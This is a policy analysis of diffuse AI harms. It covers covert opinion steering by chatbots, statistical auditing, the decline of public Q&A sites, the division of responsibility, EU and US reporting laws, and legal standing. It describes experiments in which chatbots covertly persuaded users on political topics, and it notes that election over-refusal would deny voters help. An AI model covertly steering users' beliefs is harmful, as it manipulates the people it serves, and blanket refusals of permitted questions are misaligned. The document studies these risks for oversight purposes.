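Eight weeks of using a covertly persuasive chatbot moved opinions on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary). Another group had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a basic income of $1,500 a month, the estimated shifts were 1 percentage point for the covert chatbot and 21 for the open conversation. The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten of its users never encountered the topic, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested conversation topics after five weeks to create more openings.

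This is good evidence for the view that fears about AI misinformation are exaggerated, and other work supports it. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seeking information, writing and processing documents made up 89.5% of what users did in political conversations. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found shifts of 2.5 to 4 percentage points. It found no clear gain from tailoring messages to the individual, or from conversation over a single generic message, though Hackenburg and colleagues, with a much larger sample, found conversation more persuasive. Persuasion can also leave people better informed. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about a misconception they held about economic policy, and the conversations reduced it.

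This evidence is only partly reassuring. Velez and colleagues tested one issue with a deliberately restrained instruction, and participants knew they were in a study. A determined company could also train a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude for help in deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures, where many voters probably have weaker opinions and fewer other sources. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), in which models urged people to sign real British petitions, found that persuasion can affect behaviour as well as opinions.

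*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that random assignment lets researchers estimate the effect of being assigned to a chatbot, but not the effect of what the chatbot then said, because participants steer their conversations differently. An overseer could therefore conclude that a particular version of a chatbot shifted opinion without knowing which of its answers were responsible.

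### How small an effect a trial can detect

Velez and colleagues note that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. If a chatbot with 10 million users shifted support for a party among them by 0.1 percentage point, it would change the position of 10,000 people. Nobody could identify them, because opinions also change for many other reasons.

A simple trial would give one random group of users the suspect version and another a neutral version, and then compare support for the party. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

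$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \cdot 2p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Here $p$ is the party's baseline support and $d$ is the shift to be detected. The value of $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 if the researchers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. The value of $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84 if they want an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is real. With support near 50%,

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.5}{0.001^2} \approx 3.9 \text{ million}$$

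The two groups together would include nearly 8 million of the 10 million users. The trial would also expose 3.9 million voters to the suspected version and, if the suspicion were correct, change the position of about 3,900 of them. Because $d$ is squared, detecting an effect ten times smaller requires a trial a hundred times larger.

| Shift in support | People changed among 10 million users | People needed in each group |
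|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 1,000,000 | about 390 |
| 1 percentage point | 100,000 | about 39,000 |
| 0.1 percentage point | 10,000 | about 3.9 million |

The same arithmetic helps in interpreting null results. The 1-point shift that Velez and colleagues estimated for covert persuasion has a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Among 10 million users, this is compatible with anywhere from 160,000 people moving in the opposite direction to 370,000 moving in the intended one. The standard error was 1.36 points, and multiplying it by 2.8 (the sum of the two $z$ values) shows that the trial could reliably detect only a shift of at least about 3.8 points on this question. Their index of three questions was more sensitive and detected a small effect. When a company reports that it found no effect, the overseer should ask for the smallest effect its trial could reliably have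 detected.

A trial needs fewer people if researchers ask for opinions before it as well as after. If the earlier answers account for three-quarters of the variation in the later ones, the trial needs about a million people in each group instead of 3.9 million. Studying only the people who were exposed can reduce the number much further. If all 10,000 changes occur among 100,000 users who asked for voting advice, the shift among them is 10 percentage points, and 390 people in each group would be enough. Usually only the company can identify those users. It could run the trial itself under the overseer's supervision, although participants should know that they are in a study, especially before an election.

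Testing output is easier still. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so auditors can repeatedly give the chatbot the same prompts and look for changes. The formula above, adapted for two different error rates, shows that about 700 answers from each of two chatbots are enough to distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 15%. This audit does not measure how many people changed their minds. But the model statement of interest defines the setback as steering by a widely used source, so proof of skewed output and wide use would establish it.

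### Measuring the supply of public knowledge

Nobody could withhold ChatGPT from a random half of the world's programmers, so evidence about the epistemic commons comes mostly from natural experiments, in which an outside event changes conditions at a known time or for some people only. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, studied 1.8 million questions and 2.5 million answers that users posted on Stack Overflow in the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. They used an interrupted time series, which for a single group of users has the form

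$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 (t - T) D_t + \varepsilon_t$$

$Y_t$ is the number of posts in week $t$, and $T$ is the week of the release. $D_t$ is 0 before the release and 1 after it, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random variation. The first two terms extend the pre-release trend as a baseline. The coefficient $\beta_2$ measures any sudden jump away from that trend, and $\beta_3$ measures any change in its slope.

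Kim and colleagues found that people who had mostly asked questions now asked fewer and posted more answers. Those answers came to resemble ChatGPT's more closely, and askers accepted a smaller share of them. People who had mostly answered questions posted fewer answers, but askers accepted a larger share of them. A count of total answers would have hidden the decline in answers from the site's established contributors.

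The choice of baseline can greatly change how large a harm appears. The monthly number of new questions on Stack Overflow almost halved between March 2014 and November 2022, then fell to under a thousand by September 2026. If questions had kept falling after ChatGPT's release by the same average number each month as before, users would have posted about 66,000 in September 2026, or about 82,000 if they had kept falling by the same percentage. On these estimates, the old decline accounts for more than 60% of the fall since 2014, but only 25% to 40% of the fall since November 2022. The old decline probably looks a little too steep because it is measured from the site's busiest month. An overseer would therefore be badly wrong to attribute the whole fall since 2014 to AI, or to dismiss the fall since 2022 as a continuation of the old decline.

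A break in the trend does not prove that AI caused it, since other things may have changed at the same time. Researchers therefore look for places or periods that the AI release did not affect. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with similar platforms and, as *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) notes, with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Han and colleagues found that common topics declined relative to rare ones after the release. When they repeated the analysis on data from 2019 to 2022, they found no similar shift, which makes it less likely that the change would have happened anyway.

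The effect also differs between communities. *Good Question!* (2026) cites work showing no comparable drop in Reddit's programming communities, which have stronger social ties. It also cites evidence that photographers on the image site Unsplash uploaded less and left at higher rates after their pictures appeared in an AI training dataset. Kim and colleagues cite a study finding that Wikipedia page views and editing fell more for articles that overlapped heavily with ChatGPT's answers, and another finding that newcomers to Reddit posted more on factual subjects. These studies suggest that public contributions fall most where a chatbot's answer is a close substitute and people have little other reason to take part.

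All of these studies measure contributions, but a statement of interest should name a function. If the function is to let programmers find and correct answers in public, an overseer could sample new programming problems each year and record how many have a correct public answer within a month. That indicator would detect a loss even if the number of posts did not fall, and would not show a loss if people had moved to another open site.

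### Why trust is a poor indicator

Surveys can show that people trust an institution less, but not whether they are right to. Uuk and colleagues cite earlier work showing that AI-made fake content lowers trust in general, but if fakes are common, it is sensible to be more sceptical of videos. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of American news articles. This is a useful indicator of how journalism is changing, but an AI-written article may be accurate, and a reader who checks sources more carefully after hearing the figure has not been harmed.

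Trust in a system can stay the same when it should fall. After eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot, participants in the experiment by Velez and colleagues were slightly more likely than the control group to find it biased, and less willing to continue using it, but they trusted it about as much. Trust can also fall for a bad reason. DiGiuseppe and Robison told some participants that ChatGPT was biased against their political party, which reduced their trust in AI and made the chatbot 28% less effective at correcting their misconceptions. An overseer who relied on trust scores in these studies would have investigated the chatbot that was correcting misconceptions and missed the covert persuasion.

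The remedy is to measure trustworthiness separately from trust and compare the two. Marchal and colleagues propose judging AI systems by their demonstrated competence, by whether others can test and refute their claims, and by their intellectual conduct. In Detroit, an overseer could track how often police facial recognition misidentifies residents of different skin colours, and ask the same groups how far they rely on the police. If errors fall but trust stays low, the police may need to publish better evidence of the improvement. If errors continue while trust rises, residents are worse off than a survey of trust would suggest.

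### Dividing responsibility among many contributors

Once an overseer has shown that a harm is real, it still has to decide who contributed and by how much. Courts have occasionally divided responsibility by market share. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman said that DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, had injured her. She could not identify which company had made the pills, so the Supreme Court of California allowed her to recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to their market shares.

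Market share works best when the products are nearly identical, as the pills were, but chatbots differ in accuracy. If one chatbot answers a million voting questions and gets 10% wrong, while another answers 300,000 and gets a third wrong, each has given 100,000 wrong answers, but market share would assign 77% of the responsibility to the first company. Chatbots also differ in persuasiveness. Velez and colleagues, citing *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), report that Claude Sonnet models tend to be more persuasive than models from OpenAI, Google or xAI. An overseer could weight each company's share by its error rate, but this would still leave out contributors that don't sell chatbots. Schaul and Duncan found that chatbots often got their wrong answers from websites that appeared to be partly AI-written.

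A company's marginal contribution is how much smaller the harm would have been without it. This measure can fail completely for accumulative harms, which begin at a threshold, even though it seems fairer. For example, a public question site might have 16,000 volunteers and need 10,000 to keep its answers reliable. If company A's chatbot draws away 5,000, company B's 4,000 and company C's 3,000, only 4,000 remain and the site fails. Without A, the site would have kept 9,000 volunteers and still failed. It would also have failed without B or without C, so each company can correctly say that its absence would not have saved the site.

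One solution is the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It considers every order in which the companies might have arrived, and each company's share of the responsibility is the fraction of those orders in which it tips the site over the threshold. In this example, any two companies are enough to make the site fail but one alone is not, so each bears a third of the responsibility, even though A drew away 42% of the departing volunteers and C only 25%. The method ensures that someone is responsible, but it requires the overseer to know the threshold and to estimate what would have happened with combinations of companies that never occurred. If A had never existed, for example, many of its users might have gone to B.

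A duty triggered by size would require every company above a certain number of users to monitor its effects on the shared good, even if no one has shown that the company damaged it. The EU's AI Act takes a related approach, since its definition of systemic risk, which Uuk and colleagues quote, refers partly to a model's "reach". But any threshold exempts smaller contributors. Two hundred operators with 50,000 users each together have as many users as one company with 10 million. Even one small operator can do a lot of damage, for instance by flooding a public consultation with machine-written comments.

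Model size is a worse trigger for duties than the number of users. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small, freely available model and used a second model to select its most persuasive replies. Its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which matched or exceeded that of a much larger OpenAI model. The number of users is a reasonable basis for deciding who must measure and disclose, since those tasks do not depend on fault, but a poor one for deciding who should pay for damage, because a large company may have caused very little of it.

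### Who should have to prove what

Because small effects are hard to detect, whoever bears the burden of proof will often lose. An overseer that had to prove a shift of 0.1 percentage point before acting would need a trial with nearly 8 million people, so in practice it would never act. Environmental law offers an alternative, the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying measures against serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version requires the company to prove that its product is safe.

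There is a good case for placing more of the burden on the company, which decided to release the product, earns money from it, and holds the data that could settle the matter. Uuk and colleagues conclude that AI providers should bear responsibility for potential costs to society. Some losses are also hard to reverse. Experienced volunteers who leave a public site may not come back, and countries rarely rerun elections because voters received bad advice.

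The stronger version requires proof that no company could supply. Proving that a chatbot shifts opinion by less than 0.1 percentage point takes at least as large a trial as proving that it shifts opinion by that much, so a company held to this standard could never release anything. Precaution can also do harm. A chatbot that refuses every question about elections will mislead nobody, but it won't help a voter who needs a registration deadline. And precaution based on the most alarming studies can be badly out of proportion, since a single overt conversation had ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion.

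It makes more sense to let the standard of proof depend on the proposed measure. Let $p$ be the probability that the harm is real, $L$ the loss from failing to act if it is, and $C$ the cost of acting if it isn't. Acting is better on average when $pL > (1-p)C$, which means when

$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If failing to act against a real harm would be nineteen times as bad as acting needlessly, a probability of harm above 5% is enough to justify acting. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the probability has to exceed 50%. The overseer needs to estimate only the ratio of the two losses, not a money value for either. Disclosing how many people asked its chatbot for voting advice takes a company little effort, so a modest suspicion of harm justifies requiring it. Withdrawing a popular chatbot just before an election would deprive many people of something useful and might itself look like interference,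 so it requires much stronger evidence. People will judge the ratio differently, so the overseer should publish the one it used.

The burden of proof can also shift during a case. The overseer, or whoever brings the complaint, would first have to show that a repeatable test produces skewed or false output and that the system plausibly reaches many people. The company would then have to provide its usage totals, its record of changes to the system and the results of its own tests. If it refused, or had kept no records, the overseer could assume the highest exposure consistent with the other evidence. The Dutch authority's comparison of four chatbots with two voting aids would meet the initial requirement. It would justify demanding the companies' data and retesting the chatbots before the next election, but it would not justify a finding that the chatbots had changed the result of the last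 one.

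## What AI developers and authorities must already assess and report

An overseer who wants a company's usage figures or test results usually needs a law that requires the company to provide them. Several laws already require developers and public authorities to assess or report certain harms, and any of these duties can bring a diffuse harm under oversight if its wording covers that harm. As a hard case, suppose a research group samples new programming problems every year, and the share with a correct public answer within a month falls from 80% to 50% over five years as people turn to chatbots. Nobody has suffered a distinct injury, no company has obviously broken a rule, and the decline did not begin on any particular day.

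### Systemic risk under the EU's AI Act

The widest opening is the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which the EU left unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a systemic risk has three features:

- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.
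- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on a model.

Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate other models as having systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel.

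The fall in public answers is plausibly a negative effect on society as a whole. The condition about capabilities is harder to meet. Programmers began leaving Stack Overflow for ChatGPT, released in 2022, and much cheaper models can now do the same job, so a developer could argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models. But Han and colleagues found that the questions people still ask in public are increasingly advanced. If only the newest models can answer those questions, those models threaten a part of the commons that older ones did not. An overseer relying on the definition should therefore measure hard questions separately.

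The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives developers one way to comply. Before releasing a model, a signatory lists the risks that could be systemic, works out how each might come about, estimates its probability and severity, and decides whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It must identify any others itself, guided by examples such as risks to democratic processes and to freedom of expression and information.

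Shared knowledge is not among the code's examples. The code also describes features that help to show a risk is systemic. The fall in public answers has some of these features, since it grows with a model's reach and is hard to reverse, but it does not happen quickly. A conscientious company could include the decline in its assessment, but it could also reasonably defend leaving it out.

Outsiders have some influence over what goes on the list. Signatories must take account of relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, so the research group could send its yearly figures to the office and ask it to pass them on. The code also requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and forbids retaliation against evaluators who follow certain rules. This access would help someone repeat the Dutch comparison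 of chatbots with voting aids, but it wouldn't show how many people had stopped answering questions in public.

The code also defines "harmful manipulation" narrowly, as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. The chatbots' bias in the Dutch case was apparently not deliberate, so it would probably have to count as a risk to democratic processes, which companies assess only if they identify it.

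The Act's ban on manipulative AI does not fill this gap, because it covers deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions only if they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to a person or group. Smuha criticised the 2021 draft of the ban for requiring physical or psychological harm. The final wording covers more kinds of harm, but it still requires an actual or likely victim.

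### How companies treat manipulation

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules on severe risks, included a threshold for persuasion. It reserved the level "Critical" for a model able to "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the threshold in April 2025, saying that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the threshold and the company's reason in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the reason unconvincing.

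Other specialists disagreed about the change. Goldman and Kahn (*OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025) quoted a critic who called the change a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. A safety researcher from outside OpenAI told them that the company could reasonably handle persuasion through its terms of service, because it is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than, for example, help with a chemical weapon. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues weaken part of this argument by showing that a trial can measure how persuasive a model is. But developers can find out how often ordinary users have such conversations only after release.

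OpenAI has since added manipulation back to its documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the European code and California's law on advanced AI, defines harmful manipulation to include election interference and campaigns to "undermine democratic processes". The framework describes three levels of capability for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control. Manipulation has its own heading but no levels, and the framework calls the company's approach to it "exploratory". OpenAI also estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks but not of manipulation, and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests before it.

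This seems hard to reconcile with the code of practice, which requires measurable levels for all four compulsory risks and allows other criteria only for risks that a company has identified itself. OpenAI's public document is a summary, so the full version that the AI Office receives may contain more.

Defining a capability level lets a developer report that a model may have reached it. In August 2026, a few days after tests of an unreleased model showed large advances in hacking ability, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level. No test result could lead to a similar announcement about manipulation, because OpenAI has published no level for it. Monitoring after release is still a sensible way to catch organised influence campaigns, which depend on who uses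 the model and how, but it would catch an unintended bias in voting advice only if somebody was looking for one.

Google DeepMind went further in September 2025, when it added a capability level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, covering models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but made no commitments about it because it thought the capability was too poorly understood. Anthropic instead prohibits election interference in its usage policy. All these rules concern people or models that manipulate others. None would apply to the fall in public answers, because a chatbot that gives programmers accurate answers in private does not manipulate anyone.

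### Thresholds for incidents and catastrophes

Reporting duties depend on how a law defines harm. The best-known US state laws on advanced models are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025. The table compares their thresholds with the AI Act's definition of a serious incident.

| Law | Harm that counts | Would the fall in public answers count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Only if it involved a breach of such an obligation |
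| California SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident | No |
| New York RAISE Act, "critical harm", as the legislature passed it | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage to money or property | No |

The American laws also count a harm only if it has a particular kind of cause, such as a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction or committing a serious crime with little human involvement. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so the difference between 50 and 100 casualties now matters less.

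Diffuse harms are left out even when the loss is large. If five million programmers each lost an hour a month because they could no longer find public answers, and an hour of their time was worth $30, they would lose $1.8 billion a year. That loss would not qualify, because working time is not property and a decline over five years is not a single incident.

The European list includes one shared good, the environment. A company may therefore have to report serious damage to a river even if nobody owns the river or falls ill. Adding elections or public knowledge to the list would follow the same principle, although "serious harm" to either would be much harder to define than serious harm to a river.

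Wider wording would not be enough, because the reports are designed for events. Under the code of practice, a company must give an incident's start and end dates, the chain of events, and "the victim or affected group". It must submit an initial report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A company reporting the fall in public answers would have no obvious day from which to count the deadline.

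These deadlines suit emergencies, and filling an emergency channel with reports of slow trends could make it less useful. Trends fit better in the updated risk report that the code generally requires a company to send the AI Office at least every six months for its most capable models. That report could include a yearly indicator without anyone having to call the decline an incident.

The AI Act's definition of "widespread infringement" looks more promising. It covers unlawful acts or omissions that harm, or are likely to harm, "the collective interests of individuals" in several member states, so it includes interests that many people share and, in some cases, harm that has not happened yet. But it applies only to breaches of EU law that protects individuals' interests, so it does not cover a programmer's decision to stop posting answers, which breaks no law.

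### Public bodies and online platforms

Some organisations that use AI must also carry out assessments. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI system. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July 2026 amendments moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. This assessment therefore becomes compulsory only in December 2027.

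If a European police force planned to use facial recognition as Detroit's police did, it would have to describe how and how often it would use the system, which groups the system was likely to affect, the specific risks to them, how humans would oversee it, and what the force would do if something went wrong. The assessment would clearly cover residents of colour. It would less clearly cover residents whom the system never scans but who have an interest in fair policing. The force could include that interest, since Article 1 of the Act counts democracy and the rule of law among the rights it protects, but Article 27 does not require this.

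The force would send its results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but would not have to ask residents for comments. The EU also keeps police systems' registrations in a non-public section of its database. The 2026 amendments let organisations save work by reusing parts of their data protection assessments, according to Osborne Clarke. But these assessments focus on the people whose data a system processes, so reusing them could make diffuse harms easier to miss.

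The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to naming the interests at stake. It requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks every year, even if no one has complained. These risks include negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes" and on the freedom and pluralism of the media. If a search engine answers questions with AI summaries and fewer people visit the newspapers it draws on, its operator would struggle to justify leaving the effect on the media out of its assessment. This requirement applies to a stand-alone chatbot only if the Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine.

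Results have been modest. Companies published their first assessments in late 2024, and a coalition of civil society groups complained that they contained too little data and did not cover platform design enough. In December 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over risks to elections, after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election. A year later the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, for misleading account verification, an inadequate advertisement archive and failing to give researchers adequate access to data. An authority can establish these breaches without measuring damage to civic discourse. They also matter for diffuse harms, because outsiders need the archive and the data to find out whether there is any damage.

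### Environmental impact assessment as a model

In nearly all these procedures, the company or authority that wants to use a system writes the assessment, and an official reads it. Environmental law gives the public a larger part. Before a public authority in the EU approves a project such as a motorway, the process usually runs as follows:

1. The authority decides whether the project is likely to have significant effects on the environment. For some types of project, the law assumes that it is.
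2. The authority and the developer settle which effects and alternatives the study should cover.
3. The developer writes a report on the expected effects, including those that build up in combination with other projects, and on ways to reduce them.
4. The authority publishes the report and invites comments. People can comment without showing that the motorway would harm them.
5. The authority takes the comments into account, decides, and publishes its reasons.
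6. Where the effects are significant, the developer or the authority monitors them. Members of the public who qualify under national law can go to court if the authority has broken the rules.

Smuha bases three proposals for AI on this branch of law. The first would require an authority to publish an assessment of an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law before designing or buying it. For example, a tax authority might plan to replace its public guidance pages with a chatbot. An accountant could point out that taxpayers would no longer be able to check whether the authority gives everyone the same advice. The authority might then publish an archive of the chatbot's answers, or would have to explain why not. An assessment organised around individual taxpayers could easily miss this diffuse harm, since each of them might receive a good answer.

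Smuha also proposes independent monitoring. A new or existing body could collect and publish information about AI's effects on shared interests, as the European Environment Agency does for the environment. She acknowledges that the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, but notes that existing indexes break it down into more concrete elements. The yearly sample of programming problems is a similarly concrete indicator. A monitoring body could continue it for decades, whereas a research group may lose its funding.

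Smuha's remaining proposal is to give people procedural rights concerning AI that do not depend on personal harm. These would be similar to the rights in the Aarhus Convention, an international agreement on environmental matters, which lets people request environmental information from public authorities without giving a reason, comment on decisions, and challenge unlawful decisions in court. When she reviewed the 2021 draft of the AI Act, she found no public comment on risk assessments, no body to monitor AI's effects on society, and none of these rights. The final Act added the assessment of fundamental rights and a right to complain to national authorities, but the assessment still involves no public comment.

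Unlike a motorway, a general-purpose chatbot can be released in the EU without anyone's approval, so there is no public decision on which people can comment. Smuha's proposals therefore fit public bodies best, and she says only that policymakers should explore extending the rights to private systems that significantly affect society, such as social media platforms that have become part of the public sphere. A chatbot also changes far more often than a motorway, so a single assessment before release would soon be out of date.

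A well-known weakness of environmental assessment is that it can require a study without changing the decision. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that the main federal statute on environmental assessment does not stop an agency from causing damage it has properly studied. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the court added that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects that might follow from the one under review, and told judges to defer to agencies on how far a study should go. This is a poor precedent for accumulative harms, because each agency can leave the other contributors out of its study.

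A study can still change a decision indirectly, because officials have to defend in public a choice whose harms they have described themselves. The code of practice is formally stricter, since a company may not release a model whose risks it has found unacceptable. However, the company decides which risks are acceptable, and the public sees at most a summary of its reasoning. Combining the two approaches would deal with much of the problem. An authority would set a limit in advance, such as a maximum rate of wrong answers about voting, the company would publish its results, and outsiders could challenge them. Nobody knows what a sensible limit would be for the fall in public answers, so the evidence there may at first support only a duty to publish and respond to comments.

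### What the public can do with the information

American states have gone furthest in requiring their own agencies to keep records of the AI they use. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) examined 49 documents on AI governance from 19 states, 31 of them from North Carolina. They also interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, five before the state published its AI plan in July 2026 and four afterwards. The researchers used language models to help sort the documents by theme, but judged which provisions were legally binding themselves.

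The study distinguishes "procedural visibility" from "public contestability". A rule creates visibility if it gives the state a record of its own AI systems, including who is responsible for each one and what reviews have taken place. It creates contestability if an affected person can use it to find out that AI influenced a decision, challenge the decision and have it corrected. Gaikwad and colleagues ask four questions about any rule: who is affected, what harm is tracked, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct the problem. A rule that covers only the first two gives the state information but gives the public no way to respond.

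North Carolina began by making its agencies' use of AI more visible. Agencies already have to keep inventories of their AI systems, and an executive order of September 2025 required oversight teams. The state's rules also instruct agencies to notify people whom an AI system may affect, but under the same rules nobody can enforce this duty against the state. The July 2026 plan recommends but does not require a public feedback channel by December 2026 and, by December 2027, staff to deal with problems. Gaikwad and colleagues found no AI rule in force that gave people a right to challenge or correct a state decision made with AI, although anyone refused public assistance can use the ordinary appeal procedure.

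The interviews suggest practical reasons for this order. A governor can create an inventory alone, but an enforceable right needs the legislature, and a complaints office needs staff and money. Council members also heard from some people more than others. One said that "the big gap is the average North Carolinian". Gaikwad and colleagues warn that inventories and published plans may win public trust before anyone has real protection, which they call "legitimacy before protection". They present this as a risk to test, not as something that has happened.

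Harms with an identifiable perpetrator have the strongest remedies. North Carolina has made AI-generated sexual images of identifiable minors a felony, and people depicted in private images made with AI can sue. The diffuse harm that council members discussed most was unequal access to AI, for example in rural areas. This harm has no perpetrator and no single victim, and the state responds with programmes such as training but provides no way to file a complaint.

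The study used only one report for each of the other 18 states, so Gaikwad and colleagues could not establish whether the same pattern holds there. They also did not interview residents. They accept that an agency's duty can work well without giving anyone a right.

Their test is harder to apply to diffuse harms for a deeper reason. Contestability, as they define it, belongs to a person about whom an agency has made a decision. A benefits claimant can ask to have her own case corrected, but no agency has decided anything about a programmer who can no longer find public answers. Giving claimants full rights to notice and appeal in every state would not help the programmer. The questions about complaints and correction need a different answer for her, such as Smuha's rights that do not depend on personal harm.

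Gaikwad and colleagues make a more modest proposal, to designate an agency to answer for diffuse harms. The research group would then at least know where to send its figures. Whether the agency had to respond would depend on its legal duties, and on whether anyone could take it to court for ignoring them.

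## Who may bring a complaint in the United States

An agency that ignores evidence of a diffuse harm faces few consequences unless somebody can take it to court. In the United States, that person needs standing, which is the right to have a court decide the matter. Federal judges decide whether someone has standing before they consider whether anyone broke the law. A research group with five years of figures showing that public answers to programming problems are disappearing would probably lose at this stage, however good its figures were.

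### The federal test

The US Constitution gives federal courts power over "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court has read a test into those words, and its best-known statement of the test is in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). A plaintiff must show three things:

1. An injury in fact. The harm must be concrete, meaning real and not abstract, and particularised, meaning that it affects the plaintiff personally. It must also have happened already or be imminent.
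2. Causation. The harm must be fairly traceable to the defendant and not to somebody else's independent choices.
3. Redress. A ruling for the plaintiff must be likely to repair or reduce the harm.

Suppose a voter loses her vote because a chatbot gave her the wrong registration deadline. She can produce the answer she relied on, and a court could award her compensation if some law entitled her to it. Her neighbour never used the chatbot but believes that wrong answers damage elections. He has a generalised grievance, a complaint that everybody shares in the same way, and a federal court will not hear it.

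The bar on generalised grievances excludes harms that set nobody apart from the general public. A widespread harm can still qualify if it injures people individually. If a factory poisons a city's water, each of a million residents can sue over her own illness. But a diffuse harm, almost by definition, sets nobody apart, so anyone who wants a federal court to consider one has to find a personal injury that comes with it and sue over that. American environmental groups have been learning to do this for more than fifty years.

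### Finding an injured member

In the 1960s the US Forest Service chose Walt Disney Enterprises to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a remote valley in California. The $35 million plan provided for 14,000 visitors a day. The Sierra Club, a conservation organisation with about 78,000 members, sued to stop federal officials from approving the resort. The club did not claim that any member used the valley, because it thought its long experience qualified it to represent the public.

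In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), the Supreme Court held that damage to scenery and wildlife could count as an injury even if many people shared it, but that whoever sued had to be "himself among the injured". According to EBSCO's article *Sierra Club v. Morton*, the Court feared that without this requirement it would have no objective ground for turning away any organisation, however small or short-lived.

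A comparable case about information would arise if the federal tax agency unlawfully replaced its public guidance pages with a chatbot. An association of librarians could not sue merely because of its expertise in public information. It could sue if one of its members had consulted the pages every week and now had to do without them. Her inconvenience matters much less than taxpayers' loss of a common text to check. But the Court also said that a plaintiff with standing may argue the public interest, so the association could rely on her inconvenience to bring that larger loss before a judge.

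A year later the Court accepted a much more remote injury. In *United States v. SCRAP* (1973), an association of five law students objected to a 2.5% surcharge on railway freight. They said the surcharge would discourage the transport of recyclable materials. Manufacturers would then use more new materials, they argued, some from forests around Washington, and more rubbish would end up in the parks where the students hiked. The Court let the case proceed because the students alleged a "specific and perceptible harm" to themselves and might be able to prove it.

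A similar chain of causes for public knowledge might start with a government department that buys chatbot subscriptions for its programmers. They stop posting answers in public, so a programmer elsewhere cannot find the fix she needs. Three justices in *SCRAP* thought the students' chain too speculative. The Court has since moved towards those justices' view, so such a chain is not a reliable basis for a complaint today.

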